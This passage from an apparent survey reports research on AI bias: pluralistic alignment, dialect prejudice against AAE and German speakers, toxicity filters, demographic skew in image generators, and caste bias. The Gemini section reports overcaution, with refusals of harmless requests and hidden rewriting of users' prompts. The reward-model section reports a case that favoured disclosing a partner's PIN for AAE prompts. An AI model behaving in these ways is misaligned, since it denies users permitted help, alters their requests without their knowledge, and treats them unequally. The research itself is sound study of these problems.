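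Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased variety, and object to the original claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that only changes to training would be enough. Jiang and colleagues now describe the two approaches as complementary, but say that relying on prompts puts the burden on users. Someone who doesn't know that a model has left out a view has no reason to ask for it. The variety that prompting recovers also has the biases of the pretraining text. When asked to name US states, for instance, a model using this method named them roughly in proportion to how often they appear in a large web corpus, rather than to their populations.

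### Training for more than one view

Research on models that serve people with conflicting values is called pluralistic alignment. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from arguments, adopts three versions of this goal from earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

An Overton-pluralistic model covers the range of reasonable views in a single answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even fairly small models performed well when trained to do this. Such an answer suits a student who wants to understand a dispute, and the model doesn't need to know anything about the user. The main objection is false balance. An answer that gives equal space to climate scientists and people who deny that the climate is warming would mislead the reader about the evidence. To avoid that, somebody has to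 decide which views are reasonable, and a view outside the accepted range disappears just as it would under ordinary preference training.

A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user names, which leaves the choice with the user. In an experiment by Dierking and colleagues, one-sided training damaged a model's ability to do this. Even a steerable model may give only a stereotype of a group's views, as one did when Durmus and colleagues asked it to answer as a Russian. Steering also doesn't help people who name no perspective, and it can give others only what they already believe. Kirk and colleagues add that people sometimes want things that are bad for themselves or for others, so a developer may have good reason not to follow every preference.

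A distributional model gives each view as often as some population holds it. Xiao and colleagues designed a training method for this that replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety. In theory, its optimum matches the example above with β at 1 and an evenly split starting model, so a view with 60% support appears in 60% of answers. In practice, they had to restrict the reward for variety to plausible text, because the unrestricted version did not produce natural language. On two small models, the restricted version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%, but any error in how the reward model represents people would remain.

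*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the narrowing to maximising the average reward. The usual penalty counteracts this effect but does not remove its cause. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare but good outcomes earn more.

Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer set the target directly, and they add a second penalty for missing it. If the two penalties have equal weight, the trained model's odds are the geometric mean of the odds from ordinary training and the target odds. In the example with β at 0.1, ordinary training gives odds of 58 to 1. A target of 60/40, or 1.5 to 1, brings them down to about 9.3 to 1, so the minority answer rises from 2% to about 10%, still far below its 40% target. A heavier second penalty would bring it closer but reduce the reward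 somewhat. In a preliminary test, a small Llama model learned to favour one side of one cultural scale while the method moved its mix of views on another scale closer to the target.

Matching a population's opinions makes little sense for questions of fact, because the model would repeat popular errors as often as people believe them. On questions of value, the developer must still choose which population to match, and a model that matches opinion in Brazil will misrepresent opinion in India. The match also exists only across many conversations. A user who asks once about a contested issue gets one view, chosen by chance, and may never learn that the next person got the opposite answer.

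## Dialects

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar, shared by the people of a region or social group. Dialects follow rules, even when outsiders hear their features as mistakes. In African American English (AAE), for example, "he be doing too much" means that he habitually does too much. Standard English expresses this with a word such as "always".

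Models learn mostly from text in standard language varieties, partly because filters remove some dialect writing before training. A model can misinterpret what dialect speakers write, assess them less favorably because of how they write, or rewrite their words in the standard variety. It can also produce a caricature when generating text in the dialect.

### Misunderstanding

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six open models could recognise the mood of tweets in African American English (AAE) and standard English. The researchers collected 17,479 AAE tweets and had Google's Gemini translate each into standard English, then back into AAE. The models labelled every version positive, negative or neutral. To avoid blaming the dialect for translation errors, the researchers looked at tweets that had received the same label in both AAE versions. Gemma 3 still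 gave the standard English version of these tweets a different label 13% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 48% of the time. Llama also often labelled the two AAE versions differently, so some of its result may be general inconsistency.

The problem extends to English dialects other than AAE. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which native speakers of ten English dialects wrote informal prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models understood some dialects poorly and gave worse answers as a result. In the word game described in the previous section, post-training also improved models' performance less in Indian and Nigerian English than in American English.

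### Judging the speaker

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice against dialects with the matched-guise technique. They play listeners recordings in two dialects and ask what kind of person is speaking. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this technique for language models. Without mentioning race, the researchers gave a model a text such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or a version beginning "I am so happy", and had it complete a sentence about the kind of person who says this.

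The researchers used 2,019 AAE tweets with standard English translations. They also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things. The results were similar. For translated pairs, the test compares the probability of an adjective after each version:

association = average of ln [P(adjective after AAE) / P(adjective after standard English)]

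If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the standard one, that pair scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect did not change the word's probability.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took their adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English (AAE) included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. Overall, the models' associations with AAE were more negative than any recorded in the human studies.

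When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", although their strongest associations with African American English were all negative.

The same prejudice affected the models' decisions. They tended to link AAE with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants convicted of murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. These figures show that dialect alone can change a model's decision about a person, but they don't predict real verdicts, because no court would decide a case this way.

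Larger models were better at processing AAE but more prejudiced against its speakers. To study the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, trained without it, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. That of the hidden stereotypes barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, and the difference could be due to chance. This comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback, since the two models differ in other ways. But the researchers plausibly suggest that developers know about open racism and train against it, while the common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat AAE and standard English equally.

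Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text to test whether the models were reacting to unusual text in general. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could adequately explain the results. Each of the eight AAE features they examined, such as "finna" for something about to happen, triggered the stereotypes by itself.

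### Comparing people side by side

Hofmann and colleagues showed the models one text at a time, but an employer using a model to rank applicants would have it compare them. Kondapally and colleagues therefore had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models rated the two versions in each pair separately in one test and together in another.

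AAE tweets generally did worse in both tests, and the gap was usually larger when the model rated the two tweets together. The researchers measured the gap by effect size, which is the average difference in ratings divided by how much that difference varies from pair to pair. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by 52% on average. GPT-4o-mini's gaps grew for most traits but not all, and some other Llama models showed smaller effects than the main one. The test may also exaggerate the problem for real applicants, who differ in many ways, because the paired tweets have the same meaning and give the model little except dialect to base different ratings on.

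*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar prejudice outside the United States. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect. The researchers took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, and produced a standard German version of each. They showed both versions to ten models as the work of two writers, then asked the models to assign adjectives to the writers and make decisions about them. For example, a model had to send one writer to a recruiter for psychiatrists and the other to a recruiter for farmworkers.

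GPT-5 Mini matched the dialect writer with the job that requires less education more than 95% of the time. In the adjective test, it gave every "uneducated" word to the dialect writer and every "educated" word to the other writer. These scores measure how consistent a model's bias is, not how strong, because the prompts told the model to choose between the writers and even a slight bias could produce a perfect score. The association between dialect and rural life also has some basis in fact, since German dialects have more speakers in rural areas. That could justify a guess about where a writer lives, but not about whether the writer is careless.

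Larger models were again more biased. To check whether the models were reacting to apparent errors, Bui and colleagues garbled about half the words in the standard texts. Most models still showed more bias against dialect than against garbled text on every trait except friendliness. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendlier than others, but in the adjective test the models more often called them unfriendly.

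Naming the dialect usually made the bias worse. A writer described as someone who "writes in Alemannic German dialect" generally fared worse than one whose dialect the model had to recognise from a text. In the side-by-side test, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini also became more biased when the prompt named AAE. Both research teams see this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models were more positive when asked openly about a racial group. But the later studies named a dialect instead, and developers may have trained models not to insult racial groups without doing the same for Alemannic speakers.

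### Rewriting dialect as standard language

A model that continues or edits someone's text can replace their dialect without telling them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested for this by giving models the first part of an AAE tweet and a choice of two endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

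The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the two endings. All six assigned a higher probability to the standard ending, even after an AAE opening. This test may be biased against AAE, because AAE words often have several spellings and a model's probability is split among them. The multiple-choice test avoids that problem, and its results varied more. Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50%, and Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63.4% of the time. On a separate set of 2,000 tweets, however, Gemma chose AAE only 42.9% of the time. Double negatives, such as "ain't nobody", produced the strongest preference for standard English in every model.

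The title goes somewhat further than these tests, which involve choosing between two endings rather than correcting a user's draft. The preference would still affect an autocomplete tool, which has to choose how a sentence continues.

Reward models may reinforce the preference during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in standard English and in AAE. Software produced the AAE versions by applying rules of AAE grammar and pronunciation. The reward models picked the better answer less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. One preferred a refusal when a standard English prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was in AAE. All 17 scored standard English answers higher than their AAE translations, and they favoured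 replies in standard English even when the prompt was in AAE.

The results were different for AAE written by people. Mire and colleagues compared 2,365 such texts, mostly tweets, with standard English versions. Six reward models significantly preferred standard English, but nine preferred AAE. The software's translations may partly explain the difference. AAE-speaking students had rated the naturalness of some of them at only 3 out of 5, so the reward models could have been penalising awkward writing. But the human texts were not answers to prompts, which are what reward models normally score. The evidence that reward models penalise AAE itself is therefore mixed.

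Almost everyone who writes in Arabic has to deal with the gap between Modern Standard Arabic, which institutions use, and the regional dialects people speak, which have no single agreed spelling. Zaghouani warns of "prestige drift", in which a model processing a text gradually replaces dialect forms with standard ones, through changes that may each be too small to notice. Even careful editing can lose information. For example, if software changes the Gulf Arabic *chinna* to the conventional spelling *kinna*, readers can no longer see how the writer pronounces it. Zaghouani did not test any models, so how often this happens in Arabic is unknown.

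### Caricature

Models can also write dialect badly. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models for tweets in AAE and compared the counts of grammatical features in them with those in a sample of about 110,000 real tweets. The table shows how often five of the features appeared per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | Example | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
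|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | He be doing too much | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| No "is" or "are" | Your mama a weight-lifter | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
| "Ain't" | I ain't doing all that | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Double negative | I don't never have no problems | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| "Done" for a completed act | I done lost my wallet | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

Each model's AAE was wrong in a different way. Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did but almost never used habitual "be". GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people did. The models also rarely used the features with the same subjects as people did. The counts for rare features are less certain than they look. Dunlap and McCoy report that their software detected habitual "be" with 99% accuracy, but the feature appears in fewer than one sentence in 200, so software that never detected it would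 be at least as accurate.

The researchers also had the models play Black Americans telling their life stories. In the samples the researchers read, the narrators often came from poor, violent neighbourhoods and escaped through basketball or the army. The stories, especially GPT-4o-mini's, were still more cheerful than real interviews.

Black Americans in another study, *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), judged models' AAE more favourably. The 228 participants rated passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On a scale from −2 to 2 for sounding like something a Black American would say, GPT-4o-mini's continuations of real interviews scored 1.01, while the speakers' own words scored 0.39. On average, the raters did not find the models' AAE offensive, and they found only Llama's tweets slightly mocking.

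The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sandoval and colleagues gave the models real examples of AAE to imitate, while Dunlap and McCoy did not. Sandoval and colleagues' raters also judged one passage at a time, and a reader can find a passage convincing without noticing that the model uses "ain't" far too often overall. A model that sounds more Black than Black speakers do may be exaggerating the dialect, and Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some AAE speakers could find the extra dialect features excessive.

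### Toxicity filters and reclaimed slurs

Developers and social media companies use automated classifiers to find abusive text. Mire and colleagues cite research showing that these classifiers are more likely to label AAE tweets offensive. The classifiers learn from human judgments, and people who don't speak AAE often find it obscene. Harmless tweets can therefore be labeled offensive in the training data, and the classifiers then repeat this mistake on other people's writing.

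Slurs that a group has reclaimed are harder to classify. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the targeted groups to judge 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or a sexist slur. Six to nine people judged the posts for each slur, saying whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not.

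The annotators often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three words. When they assumed an outsider had written the n-word, it was −0.06. This figure may understate agreement, since alpha can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In interviews, annotators connected their judgments with their own experiences of the words.

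Chance and colleagues then compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google. For posts with the n-word, the average gap between the score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. In effect, the classifier scored every post as if an outsider had written it. Every post containing the n-word scored at least 0.40, including one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. The classifier also misread a British post about smoking, in which the anti-gay slur meant cigarettes.

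The researchers recruited through organisations for people who work in AI, so the annotators aren't a representative sample of their communities. But their disagreement is a problem for the common remedy of having members of the targeted group label the training data. Those labels can train a classifier to treat some uses as harmless, but they won't provide one correct answer for every post. A classifier given only the text also can't take into account who wrote it. Letting communities set their own rules would help with the disagreement, though moderators would still have to decide whose rules apply when a post reaches a wider audience.

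### Remedies

Kondapally and colleagues tried counterfactual fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the same answer when only the dialect changes. They trained a small Llama model to give the AAE versions of tweets the same ratings it had given the standard versions. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. The paper's lists of improved traits conflict, so it is unclear which ones improved. When the model compared tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording and between runs.

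Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations while it is writing, without any retraining. A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* subtracted the numbers for standard openings from those for matching AAE openings, and averaged the differences to find a "dialect direction" for each layer. To find the layers that mattered most, the researchers scrambled the model's representation of the AAE words, restored one layer at a time, and checked which restorations made the AAE ending more likely. They then added the dialect direction to the four best layers:

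new numbers = old numbers + strength × layer weight × dialect direction

Steering made the models 18 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose an AAE ending after an AAE opening, compared with 6 to 12 points for fine-tuning, but even steered models did so only 50% to 66% of the time. Steering hardly affected their choices after standard openings. Three native speakers compared steered and ordinary continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version closer to the dialect in 73% of cases, and called 5% of the steered versions exaggerated, compared with 35% of the ordinary ones. All three were members of the research team, so an independent test would be more convincing.

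Steering also made the mood labels more consistent across the two varieties, but the researchers did not test whether it reduced prejudice about jobs or crime. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. Anyone with that access could steer the model in the opposite direction and make the bias worse.

Better data would address an earlier cause. Zaghouani proposes 12 guidelines for people who use language models to help build dictionaries, text collections and other dialect resources. Under these guidelines, text by real speakers should remain the main material, and builders should label anything a model wrote and store it separately. They should keep the original spellings even if they add standardised ones, and native speakers should review everything before release. Builders should also track how often distinctive dialect words appear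 in each version, to catch any drift towards the standard language. Dialect communities would help decide what to collect and who may use it.

These rules would prevent some weaknesses in current research, such as the reliance on machine-made AAE. They would also make collecting data slower and more expensive, and nobody has shown how much training on such data would improve a model. Mire and colleagues warn that more data may not remove racial biases learned in pretraining.

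### Whether speakers want a machine to use their dialect

Some speakers don't want a model to write in their dialect. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety an AI system should use in seven situations, including customer service, teaching and text messages. Most wanted either standard English or the option to switch. Standard English was especially popular for email, while more people accepted a system that automatically matched their dialect in text messages. *Rejected Dialects* also cites an experiment, *Finding A Voice* (2025), in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

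Discrimination may explain some of these preferences, since people who have suffered for using AAE at work have good reason to avoid it there. Developers are still not entitled to overrule those preferences. Dunlap and McCoy also worry that companies could profit from Black Americans' speech without credit or payment. Sandoval and colleagues believe the benefits of offering AAE outweigh the risks, as long as users can choose it.

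These preferences complicate the findings about rewriting, because a reward model that favours standard English replies to AAE prompts may match what some users want. Autocomplete differs from a chatbot's reply because the text goes out under the user's name, so a tool that switches to standard English changes how the user sounds.

The objection to imitation does not apply to the other failures, because a model can understand AAE and judge its speakers fairly without writing it. Mire and colleagues point out, however, that a model that reads AAE well could make it easier to monitor the people who write it.

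## How models portray communities in images and stories

A model can misrepresent people who never use it, because other users ask it for pictures and stories about them. Someone who asks for a picture of "a doctor" rarely specifies the doctor's gender. A sentence can leave gender unstated, but a realistic picture has to show a particular person, so the image generator fills in the missing details.

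### From a prompt to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a picture, the model starts from noise and removes a little at a time, often over about 30 steps. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which steer each step towards pictures with similar captions. If most of the training pictures captioned "doctor" show men, a prompt for a doctor will usually produce a picture of a man. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions and found that gender bias begins in the text encoder, before the picture takes shape.

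Generated pictures of an occupation can have a more unequal gender split than the occupation itself, even if the training pictures match it exactly. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones, probably because people mention what they find unusual. Suppose an occupation has 20 women and 80 men, and the training data contain one picture of each person. At those rates, the captions would leave out gender for about 6 of the women and 56 of the men. A prompt that doesn't mention gender most resembles those 62 captions, and only about 10% of them describe women, so a model that learned its data perfectly would show women at half their real share of the occupation.

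The figures for engineers fit this explanation. Women were 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images, but 10% of the engineers in images whose captions didn't mention gender. They were also 10% of the engineers in the images the model generated.

### The first audits

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) had Stable Diffusion draw 100 faces for each of ten occupations. Their classifier labeled 99% of the pictured software developers as white, whereas 56% of software developers in the United States are white. It labeled every pictured nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as a woman. The classifier relied on CLIP, the same encoder that guides Stable Diffusion, so a flaw in CLIP could affect both the pictures and the measurement.

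More specific prompts did not always prevent stereotypes. Most pictures of "a white poor person" still showed people with dark skin. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for a wealthy African man and his house, the man wore a suit but the house stayed the same. When asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, OpenAI's DALL·E drew a visibly disabled person listening to someone else. The researchers deliberately chose striking examples, so these illustrate possible failures without measuring how common they are.

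In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) studied generated pictures of workers in 146 occupations without assigning a gender to each invented person. They generated other pictures from prompts that named a gender and ethnicity, and sorted these into 24 groups of similar pictures. They then checked which groups the pictures of workers most resembled. In the 20% of occupations closest to an even gender split, women held 47% of the jobs. For these occupations, only 32% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 6% of DALL·E 2's fell into groups associated with the word "woman".

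The result for DALL·E 2 is surprising, because Bianchi and colleagues had found that DALL·E's pictures of workers showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that it had added a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures more diverse, and many people suspected that it was adding words to users' prompts. Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had altered their prompts.

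### What has improved

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) ran the same test on four generations of Stable Diffusion, using 2,000 pictures from each. Women hold about half the jobs in the 20 occupations the researchers chose, counting each occupation equally.

| Model | Men in pictures | Women's shortfall against the US workforce | White people in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 56.7% |
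| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 57.1% |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 62.0% |

Only the newest of the four models was better on gender than the oldest, and none was better on race. The gains on gender also varied by occupation. Women are 82% of US social workers, and their share of the social workers pictured rose from 22% in version 2.1 to 55% in version 3. But 98% of version 3's pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier models. Women are 9% of US pilots, so version 3 underrepresented them, whereas the earlier models had overrepresented them.

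*BiasIG* (2026) also tested SDXL, and found that it and other newer open models were relatively balanced by sex but poorly balanced by race. Differences in prompts may explain the conflicting results on sex, since Gupta and Brown found that rewording a prompt could change the share of men considerably, especially in version 3.

Overall averages can also hide stereotypes. A model that drew only male pilots and only female nurses could still draw equal numbers of men and women overall. *BAFIS* (2026) reports that DALL·E 3 drew men and women about equally often. But *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), which included DALL·E 3, found that the split between men and women differed significantly from even in about 92% of the combinations of model and profession.

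Commercial models have strong defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures with four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. Software classified about 96% of the people from each model as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black. The results from OpenAI's model depended heavily on wording, with men in 99.2% of the pictures for "a human being" but only 27.5% of those for "someone". Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier bias toward men, but the study couldn't test this.

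Models therefore no longer all default to men, but they still default to white people almost as much as before. Video generators have similar associations. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely OpenAI's Sora associated 17 occupations with men and with white people. The strength of these associations closely tracked the share of men (correlation of 0.93) and white people (0.83) in each occupation in the US workforce.

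### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes users' complaints that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google then stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

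The next day, 23 February, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The feature used an image model called Imagen 2, and Google had "tuned" it to show a range of people. Raghavan argued that users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. He said the feature failed because the tuning did not allow for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people, and because the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. He wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group, and would test the feature extensively before restoring it.

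Raghavan did not say how Google tuned the model. Adding an instruction to every prompt to show people of different ethnicities would produce pictures like these, but Google's explanation neither confirms nor rules this out. Google said it intended the diversity but not the historical errors. Some commentators called the pictures "woke", while others blamed a clumsy attempt to reduce bias and serve a global audience. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, of The Future of Free Speech, report that Adobe's Firefly had a similar problem.

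To correct for under-representation, an image model can vary the people it shows by default. This is reasonable for a picture of someone walking a dog, because many different people walk dogs. Applying the same rule to German soldiers of the 1940s misrepresents who served the Nazi regime and shows people wearing the uniform of a regime that persecuted them.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how diversity instructions affect historical accuracy, using 756 examples of groups in historical events. They asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of each group, used software to classify the faces, and compared the results with information from Wikipedia. With no diversity instruction, the pictures were 64.9% accurate about which racial groups were present. Adding "from diverse racial groups" reduced this to 56.6%. When a language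 model first looked up who had taken part and added those facts to the prompt, accuracy rose to 68.6%, even with the diversity instruction.

The software sorted faces into seven racial categories. Even without the instruction, the average picture contained about 1.3 more of these categories than were present at the historical event, and with the instruction it contained about 2 more. Some of the extra categories may be classification errors, but such errors would probably affect both sets of pictures.

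A debiasing instruction that ignores context can also reinforce a stereotype. Sun and colleagues added one to their prompts for Sora, and it shifted the videos of every occupation towards women and Black people. This reduced the imbalance in jobs associated with white men. But Sora already associated janitors and postal workers with Black people, and the instruction strengthened that association.

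### The dispute over diversity instructions

People who favour diversity instructions can argue that no neutral picture exists. A developer who adds nothing to the prompt "a person" has still chosen what users will see, which in Balestri's test was a white person about 96% of the time. Fixing the training data would take longer than adding an instruction, and might not change the result if gender still appears in captions mainly when it is unusual.

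Opponents can reply that a hidden instruction changes what the user asked for. An illustrator who wants a picture of a Norwegian village in 1900 may get something else without knowing why. The developer must also decide which groups to add and how often, and many users would dispute the choice. Defaults inherited from training data are biased too, but they don't involve secretly rewriting the user's request.

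Both sides could accept an instruction that applies only when the prompt and its historical setting leave the person's identity open. Google says it intended this, and the results of Wan and colleagues suggest that checking the facts first makes such an instruction more practical. Letting users see and delete the added words would answer the complaint about secrecy. Neither step settles whether pictures of chief executives should match the workforce, the population or an equal split.

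### One voice for a whole group

Language models can misrepresent a group even when a user asks for its point of view. Some researchers and companies use models in place of human survey participants, telling the model to answer as, say, a Black woman or a person with impaired vision. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that training makes two errors likely. The model may portray a group as outsiders see it, because online text rarely states its author's identity and text that mentions a group is often written by outsiders. It may also understate the differences among the group's members, because training rewards the most likely answer.

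To test this, the researchers collected free-text answers from 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then used several measures to check which set of answers four models' responses resembled more. On the question of what life is like for the group in the United States, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people. On immigration, GPT-4's answer as a person with impaired vision focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border, as if blindness determined the person's politics.

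The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When asked about being non-binary, the models often described the same difficulty with others ignoring their pronouns. Among the human participants, one used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about disputes over who counts as non-binary. Preference training may make answers more uniform, but the researchers also found this uniformity in a model whose training data omitted moralising answers.

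Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising the temperature did not make GPT-4's answers as varied as people's. The bias towards outsiders' views largely disappeared when models judged whether a message was toxic, so the bias depends on the task. The tests date from mid-2023. Wang and colleagues expect newer models trained the same way to have the same faults, but did not test any.

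### South Asian portrayals

Most audits count categories that researchers chose in advance. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) instead asked people what they considered a bad portrayal of their own culture. The 36 participants, who had lived in or studied Pakistan, India or Bangladesh, suggested prompts and discussed the resulting pictures in focus groups. They expected a model to recognise well-known people and landmarks, but didn't expect every picture of, for example, a South Asian family to look the same.

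The participants found that the models failed to recognise some cultural subjects, treated a dominant culture as the default for the whole region, and repeated stereotypes. Qadri and colleagues describe the overall effect as an outsider's view of South Asia, similar to the one in much Western media. Counting the men and women in the pictures would not reveal any of these problems. Each participant saw pictures for only four or five prompts, so the study can't show how common the failures are. The participants all spoke English and were probably mostly urban and upper-class, and the researchers did not recruit for differences in caste, the hereditary ranking that still shapes much of Indian life.

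*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) examined caste in stories written by GPT-4 Turbo. It compared the characters in 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states with census figures. India's government recognises several disadvantaged categories of caste and tribe. In birth stories, the share of characters from outside those categories was 34 to 54 percentage points higher than their share of the state's population. Hindus were also over-represented in every state, while Muslims, who make up 14% of Indians, were nearly absent.

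The researchers then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This made the castes more varied, but in Rajasthan and Odisha, asking for "another" birth story left the dominant castes under-represented, while in Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu they remained over-represented. Some of the variety was superficial. Stories set in Odisha often described a ritual as "tribal" without naming a tribe, and 18.2% of their caste names were invented.

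The wedding stories had the opposite problem, with far more marriages between castes than really occur. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model picks each partner's caste separately. If p is each caste group's share of the population, the expected share of mixed couples is then:

mixed couples = Σ p(1 − p)

If couples were paired at random from three groups making up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, 62% of couples would be mixed. The results largely fit this formula. A model could get the castes of brides and grooms right and still hide that many families oppose marriages between castes.

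Seth and colleagues believe that GPT-4 Turbo turns a small majority in its training data into near-total dominance in its output. If so, adding more minority text might not be enough. Their explanation is plausible, but they could not inspect the training data to check it.

Newer models also stereotype castes. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to complete "The sewage cleaner is", it often answered "Dalit", the name of a historically oppressed caste group. Asked who is clever, it overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin", traditionally the highest caste. An investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, excerpted by The Living Library, found caste bias in both GPT-5 and Sora. In one test, Sora responded to the prompt "a Dalit behaviour" with animals in three of the first ten images, according to *Why AI caste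 bias is more dangerous than you think*. Ten images are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result goes beyond leaving Dalits out.

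## Political slant and the search for neutrality

Political slant is a consistent lean towards one side of a political dispute, in the content or wording of a model's answers or in how readily it helps. Most studies of slant concern the United States and find that chatbots lean left. How far they lean depends on who is judging and by what method. Developers have tried to reduce the slant, but there is no agreement on what a neutral answer would be.

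### How slant shows in an answer

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of slant. A model can present a political opinion as its own, cover one side of a dispute more fully, dismiss the user's view, repeat that view in more heated language, or refuse a political question without a good reason. An answer can therefore be slanted even if every fact in it is correct.

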